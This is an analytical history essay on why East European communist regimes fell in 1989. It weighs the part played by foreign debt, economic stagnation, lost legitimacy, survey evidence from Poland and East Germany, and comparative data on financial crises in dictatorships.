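The country was also losing workers. About 340,000 East Germans moved to West Germany in 1989, out of a population of some 16 million, and well over 100,000 of them went before the Wall opened. Many left through Hungary. Others crowded into the West German embassy in Prague, and at the end of September the East German government let them leave by train. On 3 October it stopped visa-free travel to Czechoslovakia. People who still wanted to leave now had no way out, which gave them good reason to protest.

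Those who left tended to be young and skilled. Schürer and colleagues described a "bloodletting" of labour that new investment would have to offset. They reminded the Politburo that, by one West German estimate, the open border before 1961 had cost the country about 100 billion marks. In the mid-1980s the East German government had charged Bonn DM 5,000 for each emigrant. It now received nothing for them, and each departure made the export targets a little harder to meet.

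Schürer had begun working on an answer before Honecker's fall. In handwritten notes for the Politburo meeting of 17 October, he outlined how to remove Honecker and what to offer Bonn afterwards. He proposed telling West Germany, in return for economic help, that the Wall could become superfluous before 2000. A draft that reached the Stasi on 22 October contained a request for at least 8 to 10 billion VM on favourable terms for seven or eight years.

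The memorandum left out the 8 to 10 billion and mentioned only financial credits of 2 to 3 billion VM, with the transit payments for 1996 to 1999 as possible security. It ruled out reunification and confederation. Its last page contained an offer to create conditions that would make the existing border unnecessary by the end of the century, and a suggestion that the two halves of Berlin might bid together for the 2004 Olympic Games. Schürer told the Politburo he was in a hurry because the leaders could no longer sell an open border once people in the streets or the factories demanded it.

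Someone crossed out the sentence about the border by hand in the working copy, and the final version omits it. The idea survived, however, and Krenz authorised the talks. On 1 November he told Gorbachev in Moscow that the country owed $26.5 billion, the dollar equivalent of the 49 billion VM. Gorbachev was astonished and offered no money.

Schalck had already met Rudolf Seiters, the head of Kohl's office, and the interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, on 24 October. On 6 November he returned to ask for up to DM 10 billion in long-term credits over two years, and a further DM 2 to 3 billion in hard currency from 1991. Seiters gave him Kohl's terms the next day. The party would have to give up its monopoly on power, allow opposition parties and promise free elections. Kohl repeated these terms in public on 8 November.

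The Stasi's economists had been sure that Bonn would demand further reforms in return for new credit. In a comment on the memorandum, they supported the plan but called the credit "problematic" for this reason. They recommended it anyway, because the alternative was the 25 to 30 percent cut in living standards.

The Wall opened on the night of 9 November, and the government received nothing for it. Hans Modrow, soon to be prime minister, had lost the one concession that Bonn might have paid billions for. Ten years later Schalck told Hertle that the people had "practically" acted before the leadership did.

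### What the memorandum can explain

Fear of insolvency cannot explain the protests, since the seventy thousand people who marched in Leipzig three weeks before Schürer's presentation knew nothing about a debt of 49 billion VM. It also cannot explain why the local leaders there held back, or how Krenz came to power. It may have helped to turn Schürer against Honecker, since his notes deal with both, but he was one of several plotters, and the crowds gave all of them a more urgent motive.

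The opening of the Wall also fits poorly with the idea that East Germany's leaders wanted to open the border in exchange for money, because they would not then have opened it without being paid. The new travel rules were meant to control the flight through Czechoslovakia, which had resumed at the beginning of November, and Schabowski's mistake at a press conference led to the border being opened.

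The memorandum helps to explain why the leaders thought they had so few choices. They believed that they would lose control if they cut consumption, and that without new credit they would default and have to take orders from the International Monetary Fund. They therefore saw West Germany as their only remaining source of money. A crackdown would have ended any hope of getting it, so the supposed emergency gave them another reason to avoid force, besides Gorbachev's refusal to support it.

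East Germany was closer to default in 1983 than in 1989, yet in 1983 it got credit in return for easing some travel restrictions and removing weapons from the border. In 1989 Kohl asked for free elections. He asked for more because the demonstrations and the flight of East Germany's citizens had shown him how weak its government was.

Knowing the correct debt figure might have given the leaders a few more months, or made them less eager to send Schalck to Bonn. It would not have brought back the people who had left through Hungary, ended the protests in Leipzig or repaired the factories. The 500 billion marks Kleine had mentioned was his estimate of the cost of modernising industry. It was about six times the net debt, even at 4.40 marks to the valutamark, and recalculating the debt has not removed that cost.

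## How economic failure weakened consent to communist rule

East Germany's planners feared that a deep cut in living standards would make the country ungovernable, even though its people lived behind a fortified border, could not vote the party out and knew that the secret police were watching them. This fear makes sense only if they believed that obedience depended partly on what people could buy.

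Many accounts of 1989 center on what political scientists call performance legitimacy, the acceptance a government earns by delivering material results rather than by winning elections or inspiring belief. In their early years the communist governments relied on terror and belief in the cause. They used less terror after Stalin's death in 1953, and belief faded, so they offered rising living standards in return for obedience. When their economies could no longer provide these, citizens withdrew their consent and officials began to doubt their own right to rule.

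### An unwritten bargain

Marxist belief was never widespread in Poland. Mason (1992), in *Public opinion in Poland's transition to market economy*, reports that 13 percent of Warsaw students called themselves Marxists in 1958 and 18 percent twenty years later. Before 1980, though, most Poles accepted state ownership of industry, economic planning and fairly equal incomes. Mason describes a kind of "social contract" under which people left politics to the politicians, while the state provided growth and social services and demanded little effort or commitment.

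In the 1960s and early 1970s, many Poles were moving up in society, which gave them the sense that life was improving. That movement slowed in the 1970s, and then the economy slowed too. By 1980, Poland had three times as many dissatisfied people as the average for eight Western countries. Poles were especially unhappy with medical care and housing, which socialism was supposed to be good at providing.

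Because the state ran the whole economy, it got the credit in good years as well as the blame in bad ones.

### Bartel on broken promises

In *The Triumph of Broken Promises* (2022), a history of the end of the Cold War, Fritz Bartel argues that governments in East and West had competed since the 1950s by promising their people secure jobs and rising incomes. After the oil price rise of 1973, neither side could afford to keep those promises. Both borrowed for a while, then had to impose what he calls economic discipline. Bartel writes that the Cold War ended as "a race to break promises", a line quoted in *Democracy and Discipline*, a 2022 review essay in American Affairs.

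The West won that race, in his view, because elected governments could make people poorer and survive. They had promised less to begin with, and they could avoid blame. Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve said it was only controlling the growth of the money supply, which made high interest rates look like the work of the market. Margaret Thatcher's advisers were blunter. *Stepping Stones*, a report written for her in 1977, aimed to convince the British public that an uncomfortable future was unavoidable (Carolan, 2024, *How to break a promise*).

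Communist leaders could not easily copy either method. Jaruzelski could hardly tell Poles that they had been living beyond their means when his party had been in charge the whole time. His adviser Rakowski wanted to bring the Catholic Church and the trade unions into decisions so that they would share the blame, an idea he called "co-responsibility". The party was still pursuing a version of this idea when it opened talks with Solidarity.

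Rakowski's diary contains some of the best evidence for Bartel's argument. After Mazowiecki's government imposed severe austerity, Rakowski wrote that the communists would not have had "a single peaceful day" if they had tried it. He noted that Mazowiecki faced no strikes. The country and its debts were the same, and the main difference was who governed. Rakowski had an obvious reason to think that nobody in his position could have succeeded, and Mazowiecki also had help that the communists had not, including easier terms on the debt. But the presidential election of November 1990 fits the argument well. Mazowiecki came third because Poles punished him for austerity, but they kept the political system.

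Dictatorships could also break their promises. American Affairs points out that Chile's military government imposed some of the harshest austerity anywhere after its 1973 coup. Within the bloc, Hungary forced through steep price rises in 1979, and Poland later did the same under martial law. Bartel's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about consent. Communist governments could make people poorer but had trouble persuading them that it was necessary, so they relied on force or on people's patience.

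### What reviewers made of the argument

The sociologist David Lane (2024), reviewing Bartel's *The Triumph of Broken Promises*, admires its archival research but finds other causes in the same case studies, including the American military build-up, divisions within the socialist states and an opposition with strong foreign backing. He also thinks Gorbachev's reforms made the disruption worse.

Lane's main question is whether the socialist states could have reformed and survived, as China did. He notes that Cuba survived both sanctions and the energy crisis, while Romania's political system fell without a financial collapse. Romania is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because Ceaușescu paid off the debt through harsh austerity and so broke the promise of a better life more thoroughly than his neighbours did. China and Cuba are harder for Bartel to explain. Their communist parties took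 power through their own revolutions, without the Soviet army, which probably gave them a claim to rule that did not depend on living standards.

Lane also observes that France and Norway kept state benefits high, so Western governments had more choice than the phrase "had to break promises" implies. Bartel accepts that creditors had a choice too. He said in a Toynbee Prize Foundation interview that debt relief would have solved many of the financial problems in his book and might have prolonged the Cold War.

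Carolan finds a contradiction in Bartel's account of Poland. Bartel says that Jaruzelski failed because he lacked society's trust, yet the politics of broken promises was supposed to let leaders avoid responsibility for society as a whole. It is unclear why a government would need trust to say that it was powerless. One possible answer is that people have to believe a government when it tells them there is no money, and many Poles did not believe theirs.

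### What Poles told pollsters

Poland studied public opinion more thoroughly than any other country in the bloc, according to Bachmann's *Gleichheit und Ungleichheit in der Volksrepublik Polen* (2013). The state broadcasting committee had run a polling centre, OBOP, since the late 1950s. After martial law, an army officer close to Jaruzelski set up a second one, CBOS. Academic sociologists also ran surveys, including the series *Polacy* ("Poles").

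Mason reports that when pollsters in Poland asked about trust in institutions, the party usually came last, well behind the Church. In the *Polacy* survey of late 1987 and early 1988, about a quarter of respondents trusted it. In a December 1987 survey of 1,200 people in seven Warsaw industrial enterprises, 6.8 percent did, probably less than the share who were party members.

Solidarity's ratings changed much more. Over 90 percent of Poles supported it in 1981, but only 11 to 13 percent expressed confidence in it in 1984 and 1985. Its rating recovered to 25 percent in the *Polacy* survey of 1987–88 and reached 75 percent in March 1989. The questions may have differed, but differences in wording could hardly explain swings this large.

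These figures do not follow the economy closely. Output grew every year from 1983 to 1988, yet trust in almost every institution, official or not, kept falling for most of that time. Household consumption had not recovered, however, and families notice that more than GDP. Solidarity's revival fits an economic explanation better, since it came as inflation was rising to 60 percent. But over the same months the government was starting to treat the union as a negotiating partner, which must have made supporting it seem less pointless.

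In the mid-1980s Poles mostly said they wanted a better economy. When CBOS asked what would improve the country's situation, 50 to 60 percent said getting people to work better, 40 to 57 percent said economic reform, and only 5 to 15 percent said changing the political system. Yet in a 1985 survey by the Academy of Sciences, 65 percent agreed that elections should involve competition between parties. These results are compatible because the CBOS question was about what people thought most urgent, while the Academy's was about what they approved of. Many Poles seem to have wanted political change without expecting to get it. They were bolder by 1988, when 47 percent favoured a legal opposition and 26 percent opposed it. In 1984 the two sides had been about even.

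### The Leipzig surveys

East Germany had no polling as open as Poland's, but its Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig surveyed young people from the late 1960s. Respondents filled in anonymous questionnaires in groups, and the government kept the political results secret until the autumn of 1989. The table shows the percentage who identified strongly with East Germany.

| Date | Apprentices | Young workers | Students |
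|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 41 | 37 | 43 |
| 1975 | 57 | 53 | 66 |
| 1979 | 40 | 38 | 51 |
| 1983 | 46 | 55 | 70 |
| 1985 | 51 | 57 | 70 |
| 1986 | 48 | 46 | 68 |
| May 1988 | 28 | 32 | 52 |
| October 1988 | 18 | 19 | – |
| February 1989 | – | – | 34 |

Up to 1979 the institute asked whether respondents were proud to be citizens of "our socialist state". From 1983 it asked whether they felt closely attached to East Germany, which is easier to agree with, so the apparent recovery between those years may not be real. The samples were large in most years but not representative. The smallest, in May 1988, covered 150 young workers. Even with random sampling, the 32 percent figure could be off by 7 or 8 points in either direction. The fall after 1986 is much larger than that and appears in all three groups.

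The first half of the series suits the idea of performance legitimacy. Attachment rose in the early years of Honecker's social programme and dropped in the late 1970s as the economy faltered. (Western governments also recognised East Germany as a state in the early 1970s, which gave many of its citizens some pride in it.)

The 1980s fit much less well. Attachment was high in 1983 and 1985, soon after the emergency exports of 1982 had taken goods away from East German shoppers. One reason may have been fear of nuclear war. Hofmann writes that most East Germans, including the young, approved of Honecker's continued dialogue with the West in those years, when Moscow was less willing to talk. Attachment collapsed between 1986 and 1988, although real incomes were rising by official figures and there was no new shock comparable to the credit stop.

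The share of East German apprentices who were fully convinced that socialism would prevail throughout the world fell from half in 1984 to 10 percent in May 1988. By then Gorbachev was publicly describing the Soviet system's failures, and Honecker's government was refusing to follow his reforms. At the end of 1988, 83 percent of the young people surveyed said they liked Gorbachev. Economic failure played a part in this loss of confidence in socialism, but much of it was Soviet failure, which East Germans learned about from Gorbachev.

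Less than a year before the Berlin Wall opened, the institute's director, Walter Friedrich, offered a different explanation in *Einige Reflexionen über geistig-kulturelle Prozesse in der DDR* (1988), a memorandum for Egon Krenz, then a member of the Politburo. Friedrich argued that people had come to think more highly of themselves and wanted to run their own lives, including where they travelled. In his view, they still valued peace, equality and social security, but they were losing interest in specifically socialist goals and had no patience with officials who lectured them. He presented this as a hypothesis that needed more research, but he was confident that without more openness and participation, people would move away from the party "to a threatening extent" within one to three years.

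### Did people answer honestly?

Fear could have distorted all of these results, since an apprentice filling in a form for a state institute had little to gain by criticising the party. Polish researchers knew the problem well. *The Institutional Context of Social Investigations in Poland* reviews studies from 1956 to 1987 of how respondents regarded surveys, including the effect of the survey's sponsor.

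Bachmann nevertheless thinks the Polish polls are usable. Falsifying them would have deceived the officials who had ordered them, and inventing the numbers would have been cheaper than sending out interviewers. The pollsters were more likely to soften their commentary than to change the data. Many respondents answered "don't know" to questions that seemed risky, but pollsters from the period recall that people were more willing to take part than they were after 1990, because they welcomed the chance to give their opinion. Bachmann adds that the results embarrassed everyone, because they contradicted both official propaganda and the later belief that Solidarity had spoken for the majority throughout the 1980s. He mainly regrets that the original questionnaires and data are lost, so historians have to rely on the pollsters' reports.

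Fear would have led respondents to overstate their trust in the party, so the low figures for that trust are more believable than the high ones. Solidarity's true support was probably higher than the reported 11 to 13 percent, because admitting confidence in a banned union took some courage in 1984.

Young East Germans who said they were attached to their country were at least partly sincere. In 1985, 51 percent of apprentices expressed strong attachment, but only 14 percent of the male apprentices surveyed identified strongly with Marxism-Leninism, the official doctrine. People too frightened to be honest would have endorsed both. Part of the fall in reported attachment after 1986 may still have come from people becoming less afraid to say what they already thought. The surveys cannot separate this from a real change in opinion, but for the government the new openness was nearly as dangerous.

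### Comparison with West Germany

East Germans had the highest living standards in the bloc, but they measured themselves against West Germany. Honecker understood this. When he considered how to deal with the debt, he ruled out going "the Romanian way" because, as American Affairs quotes him, "the situation with the FRG does not allow for it". (The FRG was West Germany.)

For *Zur staatsbürgerlichen Identität und ihren Merkmalen im Bewußtsein Jugendlicher* (1989), a report for the Leipzig institute, Müller surveyed 486 teenage pupils in Leipzig at the start of 1989. The pupils said whether each of 25 features of East German life was a reason for their attachment to the country, was not a reason, or fell short of their expectations.

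| Feature | A reason | Not a reason | Falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Secure job prospects | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| Social policy | 48% | 38% | 14% |
| Standard of living | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Efficient economy | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| Environmental protection | 18% | 25% | 57% |
| News from East German media | 8% | 44% | 48% |

These pupils still credited the state with keeping part of its bargain. More than three-quarters valued the secure job that awaited them, and very few found it disappointing, but they felt the lack of prosperity. Müller thought that propaganda about East German living standards would keep failing as long as young people took their expectations from West German cars and electronics. However, more pupils complained about pollution and the news than about the standard of living, and fuller shops would not have solved either problem.

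West Germany had been richer for decades, so the wealth gap alone cannot explain why East Germans' attachment to their state collapsed in the late 1980s. But they were also paying more attention to the West. The share of apprentices who watched West German television every day rose from 38 percent in 1985 to 57 percent in 1988. More East Germans could also visit, since the government had eased travel while seeking West German credit. The debt may therefore have weakened consent indirectly, by obliging the government to let more people see West German living standards for themselves.

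East Germans could admire West Germany without yet wanting to join it. In a survey in the second half of November 1989, after the Wall had opened, only 20 percent of students and 40 percent of school pupils and apprentices favoured unification. Nearly half of the students said they would still vote for the ruling party.

### Officials' loss of confidence

The last step in the argument is that the people who ran the system lost faith in it. In 1986, 81 percent of the young party members in the Leipzig surveys identified strongly with the party, but by spring 1989 only 48 percent did. In Poland, a leading party ideologist was already complaining in 1983 of an "ideological crisis" and a loss of faith in socialism itself.

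Both pieces of evidence are limited, because the young East Germans had joined the party but did not decide whether to shoot at demonstrators, and the Polish party stayed in power for six years after its ideologist's complaint. Still, they are consistent with the historian Stephen Kotkin's thesis that the ruling establishments collapsed from within. Friedrich's memorandum also suggests why confidence could vanish so suddenly. He told Krenz that reports were still being embellished on their way to the leadership, which was therefore the last to learn how little support it had.

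### Can a government survive without legitimacy?

The political scientist Adam Przeworski doubts that governments fall because they lose legitimacy. He argues that people obey for many reasons, including fear, habit and the lack of anything better, and that an unpopular government is safe until somebody organises an alternative. On this view, an explanation of the collapse should not start by asking whether citizens had withdrawn their consent.

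The Polish polls support him. Few Poles trusted the party at any point in the 1980s, yet it governed without serious challenge in 1984 and 1985, when confidence in Solidarity was also very low. The party's position became untenable once Solidarity recovered. Even then, most Poles were not following events closely. In August 1988, 44 percent told pollsters they did not know that the government had decided to talk to Solidarity. During the Round Table, only about a fifth recognised the name of Mazowiecki, who became prime minister months later. Solidarity needed an organisation and a few well-known leaders more than an attentive public.

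East Germany fits his argument less well. Its opposition groups were small and had little organisation when the demonstrations began. But West Germany was an alternative that nobody had to organise, and it gave East Germans citizenship when they arrived. Once Hungary opened its border, they could choose that alternative by leaving.

If Przeworski's objection is right, economic failure still mattered, but in a different way. Price rises helped set off the Polish strikes of 1980, which created Solidarity, and those of 1988, which gave it a second chance. Governments short of money also had less to offer people who might otherwise have kept quiet. But hardship did not create an opposition everywhere. Romanians endured the worst of it, and Ceaușescu's police prevented them from organising until the last weeks of his rule.

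### Nation, religion and freedom

People also had reasons to reject communist rule that had little to do with living standards. In the Academy of Sciences survey of 1985, 90.5 percent of Poles wanted respect for citizens' freedom and political rights. The Church was among the country's most trusted institutions and did not depend on the state's economic record. Mason thinks martial law permanently turned many Poles against the government because it convinced them the system could not reform itself. In June 1989, well over 100,000 people gathered in Budapest to honour Imre Nagy at his reburial. Nagy was the prime minister executed after the 1956 revolution, and the party had called him a traitor for thirty years.

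Environmental damage mobilized people who might have avoided other kinds of politics. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media traces a surge of environmental activism across the region to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, and notes that some of the main opposition movements of 1989 grew out of that activism.

Political grievances were harder for the governments to address than shortages. A government with enough hard currency could have imported more meat, but it could not have made Poles forget martial law or Hungarians forget 1956. The bloc's leaders had offered prosperity partly because they could not offer national independence or free elections without endangering their own power. As their economies weakened, they had less to offer in compensation for these long-standing grievances.

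## Did stagnation and debt make collapse likely, or only affect its timing?

Economic failure left the Eastern bloc's governments dependent on foreign creditors and with little to offer their citizens. How far it caused their fall depends partly on what "caused" means. Stagnation and debt were necessary if the governments could not have fallen without them, and sufficient if no government in that condition could have lasted. A weaker claim is that they made collapse more likely. An even weaker claim is that the governments would have fallen anyway and economic trouble only affected the date.

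A single case can refute a claim that debt was necessary or sufficient for collapse. If a government with little debt fell, debt was not necessary. Poland stopped paying its creditors in 1981 and its communist party ruled for another eight years, so insolvency was not sufficient to bring down a government within that time. Claims about probability are harder to test because improbable events sometimes happen.

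### Why "likely" needs a period

Suppose a government has the same chance of falling every year. To last ten years it has to survive each of the ten in turn, so:

chance of falling within n years = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ

| Yearly risk | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% |

A government with a 10 percent risk of collapse each year will probably survive any given year, but probably not a decade, and almost certainly not fifty years. If a historian calls its collapse "likely" without giving a period, readers can't tell whether that means within ten years or within fifty.

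The formula also shows whether a condition makes collapse likely or mainly affects its timing. If debt raises the yearly risk from 1 to 10 percent, it turns an unlikely collapse within ten years into a likely one. But suppose Gorbachev's policy had already pushed the risk to 30 percent, and debt raised it to 40. That increase is about as large in percentage points, but the chance of collapse within ten years would rise only from 97 to 99 percent. Debt would mainly have shortened the average wait, from 40 months to 30.

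The same debt could have greatly affected whether the bloc collapsed if the Soviet leader was willing to hold it together by force, but only when it collapsed if he was not. The risk of collapse also varied from year to year. Poland's government, for example, was in far more danger in August 1980 than in 1984.

### Ten communist countries

The table compares the six governments that fell with four communist governments that survived. The Eastern bloc's debt shares come from Grieveson and colleagues. The growth figures for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia are Vonyó and Klein's recalculations, while East Germany's is the official figure and therefore too high. The entries for the four survivors are rough descriptions because their statistics are unreliable or hard to compare with the bloc's.

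| Country | Debt to the West in the 1980s | Growth in the 1980s | Soviet protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Over 60% of GDP, unable to pay | 0.6% a year | Alliance and troops | Fell, August 1989 |
| Hungary | About 75% of GDP | 0.9% a year | Alliance and troops | Fell, October 1989 |
| East Germany | About 20% of GDP or less | 3.6% a year in the late 1980s | Alliance and troops | Fell, November 1989 |
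| Bulgaria | About 20% of GDP or less, but rising fast | Slowing | Alliance, no troops | Fell, November 1989 |
| Czechoslovakia | About 20% of GDP or less | 1.3% a year | Alliance and troops | Fell, November 1989 |
| Romania | About 20% of GDP or less, repaid by 1989 | Negative by 1988 | Alliance, no troops | Fell, December 1989 |
| Cuba | Stopped paying in 1986 | Stagnant after 1985, then a deep slump | Aid until 1991, own army | Survived |
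| North Korea | In default since the 1970s | Stagnant, then a slump and famine | Alliance and aid, own army | Survived |
| Vietnam | In arrears | Weak until reforms took hold | Alliance and aid, own army | Survived |
| China | Small for its economy | About 10% a year | None | Survived |

Heavy debt was clearly not necessary for collapse in every country, since Czechoslovakia owed little and its government fell anyway. Bulgaria is a less clear example, because it suspended payments in March 1990, four months after Zhivkov's fall. Nor was heavy debt sufficient. Cuba, North Korea and Vietnam all failed to pay Western lenders, but their governments survived.

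The experience of the regimes that survived suggests that needing new loans may be more dangerous than owing money. North Korea had so little hope of further Western credit that its creditors had nothing to threaten it with. Poland and Hungary were still negotiating for credit in 1989, so they had a reason to avoid antagonizing Western lenders.

Debt is more closely related to the order in which the communist governments fell than to which ones fell. Ranked from highest to lowest by debt relative to exports in 1979, the six countries were Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Bulgaria, Romania and Czechoslovakia. Their governments fell in the same order, except that Czechoslovakia's fell before Romania's. Only six of the 720 possible orders match the ranking at least this closely, so the probability of such a match by chance is about 1 in 120.

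This ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. Hungary drops to fourth place on the debt-service ratio for the same year, and data from 1979 may not reflect conditions in 1989. Poland also had the strongest opposition and Hungary the most reform-minded party, which could explain why they went first. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if debt influenced timing.

### Stagnation without debt

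Growth slowed in all six countries in the table, so stagnation may have been necessary for collapse. This can't be confirmed, because no Eastern bloc country had healthy growth to compare them with. The closest comparison is China, whose economy was growing fast and whose government survived, but it differed from the bloc in almost every other relevant way, including its independence from Moscow.

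Stagnation was certainly not enough to cause collapse. Cuba's output fell by about a third after Soviet aid ended, a deeper slump than Poland's in the early 1980s, and North Korea went through a famine, yet neither government fell. Within the bloc, the order in which governments fell does not match their growth rates very well. Romania had the worst growth figures by 1988, but its government fell last.

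The oil shocks don't explain the collapse any better. Bulgaria's and Czechoslovakia's terms of trade suffered badly, while Romania's and Yugoslavia's held up much better, according to Grieveson and colleagues, but communist rule ended in all four countries.

The same slump may be more dangerous to a government whose people expect more from it. Democracy and Autocracy (2020), a newsletter for political scientists, summarises Martin Dimitrov's argument that communist governments' survival depended on how far their people expected the state to keep providing for them. This would help explain why disappointing consumer goods did more political harm in East Germany than hunger did in North Korea. However, it is difficult to measure these expectations before a government falls, rather than infer them from its fall.

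### Romania's repayment

Romania owed $10.2 billion in 1981, when it turned to the International Monetary Fund for credit. Ceaușescu disliked the influence this gave foreigners and decided to repay the entire debt. It fell to $6.4 billion by the end of 1986 and $2.2 billion two years later. Once it was paid off, a new law banned Romanian institutions from borrowing abroad.

The government did this by importing as little as it could and exporting food, fuel and anything else that would sell. By 1988 the country's foreign surplus had reached 9.5 percent of GDP. The state rationed bread, milk, sugar and meat, and said in its "Rational Eating Programme" that Romanians were consuming too many calories. Most flats had hot water one day a week. According to Dublin Review of Books' *Out of the Ice* (2009), the domestic electricity supply in the cold winter of 1984–85 was a fifth of its 1979 level.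 Ceaușescu still spent money on demolishing much of old Bucharest and building himself a palace.

Most indebted dictatorships choose differently. *Hungry for Change*, a study of 43 countries over fifty years, argues that rulers who fear urban unrest would rather default than take away cheap food. Default makes borrowing more expensive for years, but unrest in the capital can bring down a government within days. The study found that autocracies with larger urban populations and more imported food were more likely to be in default. Poland fits this pattern, since it chose to stop paying its creditors rather than keep raising food prices. Default is therefore partly a way of staying in power, so it is less surprising than it looks when a government in default survives.

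Repaying Romania's foreign debt did not keep Ceaușescu in power. GDP fell by 0.5 percent in 1988 and 5.8 percent in 1989, as machinery wore out and shortages grew. In December 1989 parts of the army and security forces abandoned him, and around 1,100 people died in the fighting.

Romania's government fell in 1989 although it owed no money, but the country had already suffered from debt, so its case doesn't show that a government could fall without that experience. A better test would be a country that had never borrowed and had kept its people reasonably well supplied. Czechoslovakia came closest to this, and its government fell too. Romania still supports the idea that creditors restrained governments elsewhere, because Ceaușescu no longer needed loans and was the only one of the six leaders whose forces fired on crowds on a large scale that year.

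### Six governments with one protector

If six governments each had a 10 percent chance of falling in a given year, independently of one another, the chance of all six falling that year would be one in a million. If a shared event raised each government's risk to 70 percent, the chance would be about 12 percent. Something must therefore have connected the six collapses, and debt is an unlikely candidate because the debtors had been in trouble since 1981 and lenders did not newly cut off credit to all six in 1989. The end of the Soviet guarantee affected all six, though it affected Romania, which had kept its distance from Moscow, less than the others.

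The six collapses were not independent of each other, so they are much weaker evidence than six separate ones would be. Anything the countries had in common, from central planning to bad housing, will appear to explain the collapses equally well.

The Eastern bloc countries also influenced one another. Poland's communist party negotiated with Solidarity partly because it needed credit. It then lost an election and gave up the government, and the Soviet Union did not intervene militarily. People in Prague could infer that Moscow might not defend their government either. Hungary, which also needed Western goodwill, opened the border through which East Germans left. Czechoslovakia's government may therefore have fallen partly because of its neighbours' debts, and a comparison that treats each country as a separate case would miss this.

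Communists lost elections in several Yugoslav republics in 1990 and in Albania in 1992, although neither country relied on Soviet troops. Yugoslavia had broken with the Soviet Union in 1948 and Albania in 1961, so the loss of the Soviet guarantee cannot directly explain these defeats. Debt cannot explain Albania's, because its constitution forbade foreign loans. Yugoslavia did have foreign debt, which Grieveson and colleagues put at 25 percent of GDP at the start of the 1980s and 45 percent at the end. People in both countries had just seen governments change across the rest of the region, which may have mattered more than debt or the loss of the Soviet guarantee.

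### Financial crises in other dictatorships

Researchers who want more cases have to look beyond communism. Pavlova's *Authoritarian Regimes and Financial Crises* (2021) covers 97 countries under authoritarian rule and 341 financial crises between 1960 and 2011. The table shows how often a regime ended in a given year. "Any change" includes one dictatorship replacing another.

| Type of year | Any change of regime | Change to democracy |
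|---|---|---|
| No financial crisis | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Currency crisis | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Government debt crisis | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| Banking crisis | 11.5% | 6.3% |

If the yearly risks are compounded, a government with no crisis would have a 32 percent chance of falling within ten years, compared with 64 percent for one in a debt crisis the whole time. Most debt crises are shorter, lasting about four years on average. Over four years, a debt crisis raises the risk from 14 percent to 33 percent. At these rates, a government had a 45 percent chance of surviving eight years of debt crisis, so Poland's survival for that long is not very remarkable.

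Countries in debt crises differ from others in many ways, and a raw comparison mixes the effects of those differences with the effect of the debt. Pavlova therefore also ran regressions that control for economic growth, income, oil wealth, the type of dictatorship and several other factors. A rough conversion of the results gives an average regime a yearly risk of 3.8 percent without a debt crisis and 6.7 percent with one, or 32 and 50 percent over ten years.

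In the same regressions, a fall of three percentage points in growth per person, roughly Hungary's slowdown between the 1960s and the 1980s, by itself raises the yearly risk from 3.8 to about 4.7 percent. The ten-year risk becomes 38 percent. On these figures, a debt crisis was considerably more dangerous than slow growth, although slow growth helped cause the debt crisis.

There are two reasons not to apply these numbers directly to the Eastern bloc. Dictatorships run by a party broke down less often than others, so the starting risk of 3.8 percent is probably too high for communist governments. Cause and effect can also run the other way, because lenders who expect a government to fall may pull out their money and cause the crisis they feared. In Poland, the strikes of 1980 came before the default of 1981, so a dataset that recorded only the default and the eventual collapse would omit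 the earlier unrest.

The wider research is less clear than one study suggests. Krishnarajan (2018), in *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, reviewed several dozen large comparisons of economic crises, coups, civil wars and regime changes, and found them almost evenly split on whether crises had a clear effect. Of four specifically on the breakdown of autocracies, two found an effect, one had mixed results and one found none. The last of these, Gasiorowski (1995), covered the 97 largest Third World countries. Recessions there made democracies more likely to break down but had no effect on whether dictatorships became democracies. High inflation seems to have held back democracy until the early 1970s and may have helped it in the late 1980s, which is at least consistent with Poland.

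Krishnarajan blames some of the disagreement on how researchers measure a crisis. Most use growth in a single year. If output falls by 10 percent, then 8, then 6, this measure improves every year while the country gets poorer. Poland in 1985 would look healthy, with GDP growing by 3.6 percent, although output was still below its 1980 level.

Using measures that capture such long slumps, Krishnarajan found that persistent slumps and inflation destabilised governments most, while government debt crises did so less. The apparent conflict with Pavlova's findings comes from measuring different outcomes. Krishnarajan measured the survival of autocracies by whether leaders lost power irregularly, for instance in a coup or a revolt. Pavlova's data also show no visible link between debt crises and irregular removals, but they do show a clear link between debt crises and transitions to democracy. Communists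 in Poland and Hungary gave up power through negotiations, so a count of coups and revolts would miss both cases.

Krishnarajan finds that autocrats with income from natural resources are less vulnerable to economic crises because they have steady revenue, can pay for repression and can borrow more easily. The Eastern bloc's nearest equivalent was cheap Soviet oil, which was no longer cheap by 1986. *Borrowed Time*, which covers leaders from 1981 to 2004, finds that leaders of non-democratic countries depended more than elected leaders on being able to borrow and on the cost of borrowing.

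These studies suggest that debt mattered but was not decisive. Pavlova calculates that only 18 percent of financial crises in autocracies coincided with the end of the regime.

### Bankrupt establishments and political bank runs

The historian Stephen Kotkin gives debt a larger role than these averages suggest. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), with a contribution by Jan Gross, he asks why communism fell in 1989 when dissidents had been just as brave in 1979 and 1985. His answer focuses on what he calls the "uncivil society", the party officials, managers and policemen who ran the system and controlled its resources. They made up 5 to 10 percent of the population, according to Baltic Worlds' *When debt-ridden elites left the scene* (2009).

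In the Princeton University interview *Perspective on*, Kotkin argued that communism had to be better than capitalism because it existed as an alternative to it. In the 1940s Romania had fewer than a thousand communists, but they were sure that history was on their side and were ready to kill for that belief. By the 1980s the bloc's communist establishments were enormous but had lost that belief because the gap with the West was growing. They had borrowed to catch up, had little to sell, and were repaying old loans with new ones, which Kotkin compares to a Ponzi scheme. They now depended on the capitalists they were supposed to surpass. Gorbachev then told the world that these regimes were on their own.

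Kotkin calls what followed a "political bank run". A bank cannot pay all its depositors at once, so it depends on most of them leaving their money in. When enough people begin to doubt the bank, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do. A dictatorship likewise could not arrest everybody, so it needed most people to assume that it would win any confrontation. Once crowds tested that assumption, officials gave up too.

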